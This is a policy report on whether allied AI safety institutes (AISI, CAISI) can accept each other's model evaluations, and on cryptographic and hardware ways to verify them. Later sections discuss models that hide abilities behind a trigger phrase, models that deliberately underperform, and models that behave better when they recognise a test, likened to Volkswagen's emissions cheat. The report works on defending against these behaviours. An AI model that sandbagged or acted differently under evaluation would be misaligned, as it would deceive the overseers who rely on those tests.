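For both software and medicines, a government assesses a partner's evaluators and, if it trusts them, relies on their results without repeating the tests. To assess them, it watches them do a real evaluation, reads a sample of their reports, and checks their training and independence. It returns every few years and keeps the right to refuse a result or do its own test.

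Assessing a tester's competence takes much less work than verifying each result, and the assessment would still be useful when the next model arrives. A check on a single evaluation loses most of its value when the developer replaces the model a few months later. Assessing the tester would also reduce the amount of secret material that has to be shared. For example, AISI could learn a lot about how carefully CAISI works by watching it test a model with open weights, without seeing an unreleased one.

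However, the approach assumes that evaluators behave the same way when nobody is watching. An institute that prepares carefully for its audit could still cut corners at other times, or leave out an embarrassing result under political pressure. The FDA partly guards against this by requesting reports of inspections it did not attend. It also has independent evidence, because bad medicines eventually lead to complaints and recalls. But a dangerous ability that an AI tester missed may produce no such evidence until somebody uses it.

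The seven criteria in the medicines annex give a rough idea of how AISI and CAISI would fare if each assessed the other.

| Criterion for a medicines inspectorate | How AISI and CAISI compare |
|---|---|
| Legal power to inspect against a set standard | Neither can compel a developer to give access, and there is no full standard to test against |
| Ethical management of conflicts of interest | Both need developers' goodwill; CAISI must also defend American companies against foreign rules |
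| Ability to evaluate and reduce risks | Both can evaluate; mostly developers have to make the repairs |
| Oversight of the factories in its territory | CAISI works with several leading developers; few are based in Britain |
| Sufficient resources | AISI has over 100 technical staff; CAISI had no permanent leader in November 2026 |
| Trained and qualified inspectors | Probably met, though the field has no common qualification |
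| Tools to protect the public | Neither can stop a release |

Both would fail at least the first and last criteria. The EU's AI Office would do better on those two, since the Commission can fine developers. A medicines inspectorate with so few powers would not qualify, but the criteria don't entirely suit AI testing. The FDA relies on European inspectorates to enforce standards at factories as well as to report on them. An ally that only wants to know what a model can do needs skilled and honest testers, and can leave enforcement to others.

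An assessment of an AI institute could therefore be narrower. AISI's staff would follow one CAISI evaluation from the choice of tasks to the final report, and read the complete logs of two or three earlier evaluations chosen by AISI. They would look at how the testers elicited the model's abilities, checked for faults in the tasks, and decided what to publish. CAISI's staff would assess AISI in the same way in London.

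The partners could also give each other a test with a known answer, which is hard to do in a factory inspection. AISI could train an open-weight model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, then give the model to CAISI without revealing the phrase. If CAISI found the ability, AISI would have good reason to trust CAISI's elicitation. A failure would be harder to interpret, because even the best testers might miss a well-hidden ability, but it would give both institutes a reason not to rely too much on a low score.

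This need not take five years, because AISI and CAISI would each have only one institute to assess, while the FDA had 28 inspectorates and two assessment teams. Audits would have to be much more frequent, though, because neither institute existed five years ago, and a team that was good at scoring biology questions in 2024 may be poor at testing agents that work for days.

### The case for recognising an ally's AI tests

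The most obvious benefit would be to developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), a paper on possible institutions for governing advanced AI, argues that companies will not want to provide access in many different ways or wait through many "rounds of evaluations that provide the same evidence". Belfield concludes that developers would prefer the institutes to harmonise their work. He does not propose that the institutes accept each other's results, but that would remove more of the repetition than harmonised methods alone.

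If each of the Network's ten members took the 20 working days that the European code of practice treats as appropriate, and they tested one after another, a developer would wait 200 working days, or about nine months. Testing at the same time would shorten the wait, but the developer would have to support ten teams at once and secure ten access routes to an unreleased model.

But the existing joint tests contained little repetition. AISI and CAISI used almost entirely different tasks on Sonnet and o1, so if either had accepted the other's result instead of running its own tests, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had fewer meetings, but there would have been half as much evidence. Recognition would save more effort if many institutes ran the same standard tests, which the Network's work on common methods may eventually bring about.

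It would also let the institutes specialise. Belfield suggests that one might study how models work internally while another studies whether they help people with biology. Skilled testers are scarce, so two strong teams on different subjects may find more than two weaker teams that each try to cover everything. But each government would then depend on its partner for the other subject, and might lose the expertise to judge its partner's results.

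Security, one of the White House's reasons for its September request, is another reason for Britain to accept American results, because fewer people would then handle each unreleased model. In return, CAISI would have to give Britain a proper report, but the United States currently keeps its tests of hacking ability secret.

### The case against

AI testing lacks settled standards. The Common Criteria and good manufacturing practice both existed before governments agreed to recognise each other's assessments under them, and inspectors on both sides of the Atlantic could broadly agree on what a clean factory looks like. The Network has agreed only on general points of good practice, and small differences in method can give its members widely different results for the same model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, likewise warns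 that different benchmarks and red-team tasks can lead to different conclusions about one model.

Models also change too fast for a certificate to be of much use. A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product, and the maker of a firewall may sell that version for years, but a developer can change a model's safeguards in an afternoon. The World Internet Conference sensibly recommends a review after every major update and a new test after repairs, but leaves open who decides which updates are major. If the developer decides, it has an incentive to call most updates minor.

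The strongest objection, though, is that a second test can find what the first one missed. FDA points out that even in a medicine factory, two inspectors may report different problems because each sees only what is there on the day. AI tests vary more because their results depend so much on elicitation.

Suppose each of two institutes has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If one institute accepts the other's result instead of running its own test, the chance of missing it stays at 30%. The benefit of a second test is smaller in practice, because both institutes will sometimes fail for the same reason, such as nobody having discovered the right prompt. If shared causes like this account for half of each institute's misses and the other misses are independent, both will miss the ability about 18% of the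 time. That is still much lower than 30%, and it takes one more team and a few more weeks of access.

Having several institutes test the same model is justified for biological weapons and serious cyber-attacks, where missing one ability could lead to enormous harm. It is harder to justify adding a fifth or sixth institute, since each additional team finds fewer new things, or repeating a routine test whose result would not change anyone's decision.

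Recognition could also cause the smaller partner to lose access to models. If Britain had agreed to accept American results, the White House could have said in September that Britain didn't need access to Mythos 5.1 because CAISI had already tested it. In the medicines agreement, each side has factories that the other wants to know about, and each does inspections for the other. An AI agreement would be lopsided because most of the models are American, so Britain would mostly be accepting American results.

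### What allies could accept first

The World Internet Conference recommends that countries begin by exchanging methods and testing together, then gradually explore mutual recognition of results. The history of the medicines agreement supports that order. In 1998 the two sides promised to recognise each other's inspections, but they largely failed to do so until FDA staff had spent several years watching European inspectors at work. A survey in the conference's report also suggests that few governments are ready for mutual recognition in AI. Of the 24 countries assessed, fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for recognising AI certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

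AISI and CAISI are further along than most, and could start with a low cap on which results they accept from each other, like the one in the current Common Criteria arrangement. They might accept each other's scores on public question sets for models already on sale, where a mistake would do little damage and anyone could rerun the test. They could raise the cap for subjects in which they had written the tasks and scoring rules together. The standards Britain and Canada plan to develop "to enable recognition" of security practices could be a starting point for another pair.

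For now, allied governments should probably not accept each other's test results on weapons and hacking in place of their own. This limits how much work mutual recognition can save, because those subjects take up much of both institutes' effort. The Common Criteria's exception for classified uses affects a small part of a large market in ordinary products, but a similar exception for AI would cover most of the tests that allied governments care about.

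The medicines rule, under which a partner accepts the facts but draws its own conclusions, is more useful for these subjects. If CAISI reported that a model had completed 12 of 20 dangerous tasks, and included the settings and a cleared summary of the logs, AISI could accept that result and spend its time on tasks CAISI had not tried. AISI would still decide for itself whether the model was safe enough to release. A 30-day reporting deadline would be too long before a release, so the institutes would need to exchange findings within a few days.

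Each institute would also need to keep the right to run its own test, as the FDA and the European inspectorates have. This right would give AISI less power than it gives the FDA, because a developer that refuses to let AISI test its model can still sell it in Britain, while a foreign factory that turns away American inspectors can lose the American market.

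## Technical proof of which model was tested and how

An ally without access to a model may still be able to check someone else's test of it. Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased American model and AISI receives only the report. Cryptography and secure hardware can help AISI confirm which version CAISI tested and that the model gave the reported answers, though so far mostly for models well short of the frontier. To catch missing results, the partners also need a list of tests written before testing starts.

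### A fingerprint of the weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 version. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that give the same one. The developer could hash its weights on the day testing begins and send the string to both institutes. After release, someone could hash the weights on the developer's servers. If the strings match, the two sets of weights are identical.

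Hashing a model takes very little computation. A processor that hashes one gigabyte per second would take about 17 minutes to hash a one-terabyte model. Anyone can do the whole check at home for an open-weight model of any size.

For a closed model, the second hash is the weak point, because a company could hash the tested file and serve a different one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed that secure hardware compute both hashes, and estimated that this would take one to four years to get ready. Without such hardware, the hashes can still be compared, but a match is easier to fake.

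A plain hash also can't show how much a model has changed. One more hour of training gives a completely different hash, and so does storing the same weights at lower precision. Since developers keep adjusting models until release, an honest company would often fail the comparison. Scher and Thiergart suggest a cryptographically secured version history, which could show that the released model descends from the tested one through a few recorded changes.

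The weights are also only part of what users get, because the company adds standing instructions, safety filters and settings for how random the model's output is. It would be better to hash a short document that lists all of these and the hash of the weights. The institutes that tested o1 could then have seen exactly which protections OpenAI added afterwards.

### Tests inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer with encrypted memory, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, about which program and data it loaded, using a key that never leaves the chip. Anyone with the chip maker's public key can check the attestation, even from another country.

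Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an evaluation around this idea:

1. The tester and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The secure environment starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. Its attestation covers both, so the developer and the tester can each confirm that they are dealing with the right program.
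3. The developer encrypts its weights, and the tester its code and questions, so that only this environment can read them.
4. The environment hashes everything it received, runs the test and outputs a single total score.
5. The chip signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, code and questions to the score, and the environment adds this to a public log.
6. After release, the company serves the model from another secure environment, which stops if the hash of the loaded weights differs from the one in the log. Each user can get a signed statement that the reply came from the audited model.

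AISI could check the signature in London without seeing the weights, and the developer would never see the questions, so it could not train the model to pass. The design also lets a company attest that a compressed model came from a particular full-size one. A plain hash can't show this, because lowering the precision of the weights changes the hash.

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, after compressing the model to fit Amazon's secure environments. These environments had no graphics chips (GPUs), so the model produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the secure environment, $2.61 on a normal server with the same number of processor cores, and 12 cents on the GPU. The secure environment therefore cost about 48 times as much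 as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of the normal server relative to the GPU. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model.

Speed is much less of a problem on newer GPUs, which have secure environments built in. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a measured speed loss of 2.9% on NVIDIA's H100 chip when handling 64 requests at once and 15.4% when handling one. Model size is a bigger obstacle, and in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still listed the lack of support for using several GPUs together as the central limitation. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research meeting that May, judged current systems generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes. The 8-billion-parameter trial appears to be the largest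 safety test of this kind with published figures, and no government institute seems to have reported using the method on an unreleased leading model.

The sixth step, the link to the model on sale, is mostly missing too. A Microsoft cloud service runs a language model in a secure environment and publishes the approved versions of the model, the software and the standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). But *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that neither Google nor Amazon offered attested answers through its main model service, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any such feature. It also estimated that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two or three years by adapting their existing hardware.

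An ally that relies on attestation has to trust the chip maker, and often the cloud company as well, since the two usually build these products together. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the hardware is designed to resist attacks by software. NVIDIA's paper on the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out. The leading makers are American, so Britain would be relying on one American company's signature to check another's model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which signature to trust. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model's weights or the test questions.

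The method could also ease some secrecy limits on what allies can share. At the May meeting, a speaker from the nonprofit OpenMined described audits in which even classified questions would stay hidden from the developer. The method might also have addressed part of the White House's security argument in September 2026, because AISI could have run its tasks on Mythos 5.1 without holding the model or reading its outputs. But a tester who sees only a total score cannot tell if the model misread the instructions in half the tasks. Scher and Thiergart expect secure hardware could support more flexible testing, though the parties would have to specify in advance which code may run and what the tester may see.

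### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm mathematically that a statement is true without seeing the secret behind it, so the checker does not need to trust the chip maker. Here the statement is that the weights with a certain fingerprint produce a certain answer to a certain question.

The developer first publishes the fingerprint. For each question, it runs the model, and its software turns every step of the calculation into equations and locks in all the intermediate values. The software must then answer random challenges about combinations of those equations. If one value is wrong, almost every combination fails. In the strongest recent systems, the chance that a false proof passes is far smaller than one in a trillion trillion. The checker needs only an ordinary computer and a few seconds or minutes.

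*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to apply zero-knowledge proofs to evaluations of real-world models. It combined the proofs for a set of questions into a certificate that a model with secret weights had reached a stated score. The questions were public. To make such proofs for AISI's private tasks, the developer would have to see the tasks. Secure hardware avoids this problem.

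These proofs used to be impractically slow for large models, but they have quickly become faster. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a system that proves the output of a 400-billion-parameter open-weight model from Meta. The same month, Solberg (2026) published proofs for models of about 32 billion parameters in *Sable*. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

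| System | Largest model | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per proof | Proves an approximation of the model |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, at least 41 times as long as running the model | Does not hide the weights; proofs of 106 to 477 megabytes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | 71 to 93 times as long as processing the text | Texts of 1,024 tokens; checks one token of the answer by default |
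| FlashProve-Next (2026) | 0.6 billion at full strength | About 570 seconds for a reply that took 5.5 | By default, tolerates errors in just under half of the work |

Tests are small compared with everyday use, which makes the overhead of proving them more manageable. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives that overhead as 70 to 95 times. At FlashProve's reported speed, one GPU could prove 1,000 multiple-choice answers in under three hours, since each answer is a single letter and needs only one token. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, 1,000 answers of that length would cost $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours. An ally could therefore already ask for proof of a standard question-and-answer test on a fairly large model.

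Proof is much harder for agents, which can work through hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task. Sable's longest demonstration covered 16,384 tokens, and FlashProve's covered 1,024. FlashProve can check every token of a stored reply, but only against a looser standard, and it does not detect whether someone has cut the reply short.

The proofs also apply to a slightly different version of the model. A proof needs a calculation that always gives the same result, but ordinary AI chips round their results, and the rounding can change with the order in which they add numbers. Sable and FlashProve therefore each use a whole-number version of the model. The most likely next token differed between FlashProve's version and the original in 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's two newer models, scores on a general-knowledge benchmark fell by no more than 1.6 percentage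 points. Unless the company serves the whole-number version to its customers, the proof does not cover the exact model they use.

Song designed FlashProve-Next to check random parts of the calculation that actually served the user. At the default settings, a company could skip almost half of the calculation on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the calculation takes about 6.6 times as many samples. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes this sampling approach further. Its software locks in a 7-billion-parameter model's calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a few parts on request, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove the whole calculation. The revealed parts include some of the weights, which a developer would not want to hand over often. Sable has the same problem, since about 19,000 of its proofs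 would reveal an entire closed model.

A complete zero-knowledge proof would let AISI verify the calculation without trusting anyone. AISI would still have to trust whoever confirmed that the fingerprint belongs to the model being sold, and either score the answers itself or get a proof of the scoring.

### Watching or repeating the runs

The simplest method is to second an AISI tester to CAISI, where they could sit with staff, see which model is loaded and keep a copy of the settings. This works for a model of any size and costs little more than a salary and travel. Scher and Thiergart treat inspectors as a fallback where the hardware isn't secure enough, and warn that an observer may struggle to be sure that the code they are shown is the code that runs. That weakness seems tolerable between allies that already exchange staff.

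Because a partner cannot watch every test, it could pick some of the reported results and have the developer or the institute run those tests again. The tester has to commit to all the results before it learns which ones the partner will choose, for example by sending a hash of the complete logs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that auditors have long used this approach for outsourced computing. The partner must also choose the sample itself. Song describes an earlier system in which the prover's own software drew the sample, and a cheating prover needed only 12.5 milliseconds to find a favorable one.

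Suppose 5% of CAISI's reported results are false and AISI picks 60 at random. Each pick has a 95% chance of being true, so all 60 are true with probability 0.95^60, or about 5%. The chance of hitting at least one false result is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

The check needs about the same number of picks whether the report contains 1,000 results or 100,000, so it takes relatively little work for large tests. But it often misses rare falsehoods. If 1% of the results are false, 60 picks find one only 45% of the time, and AISI would need 299 picks for a 95% chance. In a test on biological weapons, a single altered result may be the one that matters, and if CAISI altered just one result in 1,000, 60 picks would catch it only 6% of the time.

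The calculation assumes that AISI can recognise a false result, but random variation makes that difficult. Suppose an honest result disagrees with its re-run 20% of the time, because the model solves some tasks only on some attempts, and a false result disagrees 80% of the time. An honest report would then produce about 12 disagreements in 60 re-runs, give or take three. A report with 5% false results would produce about 14, which is too close to 12 to tell the two reports apart. AISI would need about 1,100 re-runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the fraud with a 5% risk of accusing an honest partner.

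Repeating each chosen task and comparing averages would help, but it multiplies the computing required. Fixing the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words also helps, but the rounding differences can still make two runs differ, and one changed word affects everything after it.

A better way is to check the recorded answer without generating a new one. The checker feeds the old transcript back through the model and compares the model's internal values with a short record made during the original run. This involves no random choice of words, so the values from an honest run should nearly match. *TOPLOC*, a method presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about eight megabytes for a million tokens. In trials on several kinds of hardware, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms.

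Whoever does the check needs the model's weights, so for an unreleased model the developer would have to do the check, either with an AISI observer present or inside secure hardware. A secure environment too slow for a whole evaluation could still handle 60 re-runs. The developer would also have to keep the tested version after release so that the re-runs could be done on it.

### Registering the tests in advance

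Re-running every test in a report would not reveal one that someone left out, because the partner can re-run only the tests it has been shown. AISI could find a missing test by comparing the report with a numbered list of planned tests, fixed before testing starts.

The list itself may be sensitive, but a hash allows CAISI to commit to it without revealing it:

1. Before CAISI receives the model, it writes a numbered entry for each planned test. The entry gives the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the time set aside for elicitation.
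2. CAISI adds a long random number to each entry, hashes the entries separately and sends the hashes to AISI. Without the random numbers, someone could guess likely entries, hash the guesses and look for matches.
3. The developer sends both institutes the fingerprint of the model.
4. CAISI runs the tests and sends AISI a hash of the logs for each entry.
5. AISI chooses entries at random. CAISI shows those entries and logs to a cleared AISI specialist, who hashes them and confirms that nothing has changed since CAISI sent the originals.

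CAISI hashes each entry separately, so it can reveal one without revealing the others. The Network's July 2025 exercise showed that registering the scoring rule matters as much as registering the test.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that registration changes what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit from the treatment. After 2000, when researchers had to state their main outcome in a public register, only two of 25 reported one. Other things also changed over those years, but the drop is hard to explain without some selective reporting in the earlier trials.

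Registration does not catch a test that was never on the list. Good testers will always run some unplanned tests to follow up on surprises, so they should have to log these and label them as unplanned. A dishonest institute could still leave one out of the log. The strongest protection would be to give testers access to the model only through an attested server that counts every request. If the logs contained 40,000 requests and the server had counted 46,000, AISI would know that 6,000 were missing from the logs. An institute could also register far more tests than it can finish and then blame a lack of time for the ones it skipped, so the list should also fix the order of the tests.

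### Two reports written for rivals

Much of this thinking comes from research on treaties between states that expect each other to cheat. Scher and Thiergart use the hypothetical case of the United States and China verifying a bilateral agreement. Their three examples of checks are locating AI chips, confirming that nobody is using known chips for a large training run, and confirming that an evaluation is genuine. Allies that test models together need only the last of these.

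*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. A full version of each layer is meant to work on its own, even against a state determined to hide a violation.

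Verification involves checking what a state declares and making sure that it has no undeclared activity. An ally mostly needs to check declarations, confirming that the named model produced the outputs and that the scores are right. AISI can do without the interception devices and power sensors because it is not looking for a secret American data centre. Spying on CAISI's testers would probably damage goodwill more than any result could justify.

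Both the chip features and the layers that rely on people are useful to allies. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, whereas the technical layers still have unsolved problems. But they caution that whether whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Someone at CAISI who told AISI about a suppressed result might also break the law if the result was classified, so the two governments would have to agree on a cleared official whom staff could safely approach.

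Allies can also accept less secure hardware. Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips could withstand a well-funded state with physical access. Between the United States and Britain, cheating is more likely to come from a company trying to meet a launch date or an agency under political pressure, and neither is likely to cut open a chip to fake a test result. Hardware that would be inadequate for a treaty with China may be good enough here, provided it also protects the model's weights from theft.

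The allies' position is harder in another respect, because the British and American institutes depend on developers volunteering, whereas both reports concentrate on governments that play a large part in AI development or can order their companies to cooperate. A developer must agree to provide the fingerprint, run the secure hardware or make the proofs. Scher and Thiergart say that outside evaluations need the developer's participation but not necessarily its honesty. A developer that has refused an ally access to a model may also refuse to provide a proof, though providing a fingerprint asks much less of it than sharing the model.

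### What a valid proof leaves open

If a tester writes poor prompts, a model may fail 18 of 20 dangerous tasks that it could do with better ones. The methods described above would still confirm the low score, and an ally might then trust it more than it deserves. The registered time for elicitation and a sample of logs would give a partner some idea of how hard the tester tried. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that elicitation was sufficient for very advanced systems, which could deliberately do badly.

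High scores can also mislead. Anthropic reported in a revised system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it reran 11 benchmark problems after blocking web pages that leaked the answers, and the model still got eight right. An attestation of the first run would have accurately certified that it got all 11 right.

Another problem is that some models behave better when they think they are being tested. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have repeatedly found advanced models noting in their written reasoning that a situation looks like an evaluation. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 treats this awareness as part of the question of whether the model could undermine the company's assessment of it. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, the fingerprint will still match the released version and the attestation will still be genuine. Sixty re-runs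 will show the same good behaviour, because the model can recognise those as tests too.

Proof that the tested model is the one in use does not show that it behaves the same way outside the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution until the test ended. The cars in the laboratory were the same as those on sale, so proving that they were identical would not have revealed the cheating. Researchers exposed it by measuring emissions on the road.

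For AI models, the equivalent is to build tests from records of real use, or to examine how the released model behaves with customers. The developer holds those records, and privacy law limits who may see them. Secure hardware may be more useful here than in the original evaluation, because it could run an agreed check over real conversations and release only the totals. But secure hardware might make the ordinary tests slightly worse, because a sealed machine with no internet connection and a fixed list of tasks looks very much like a test to the model.
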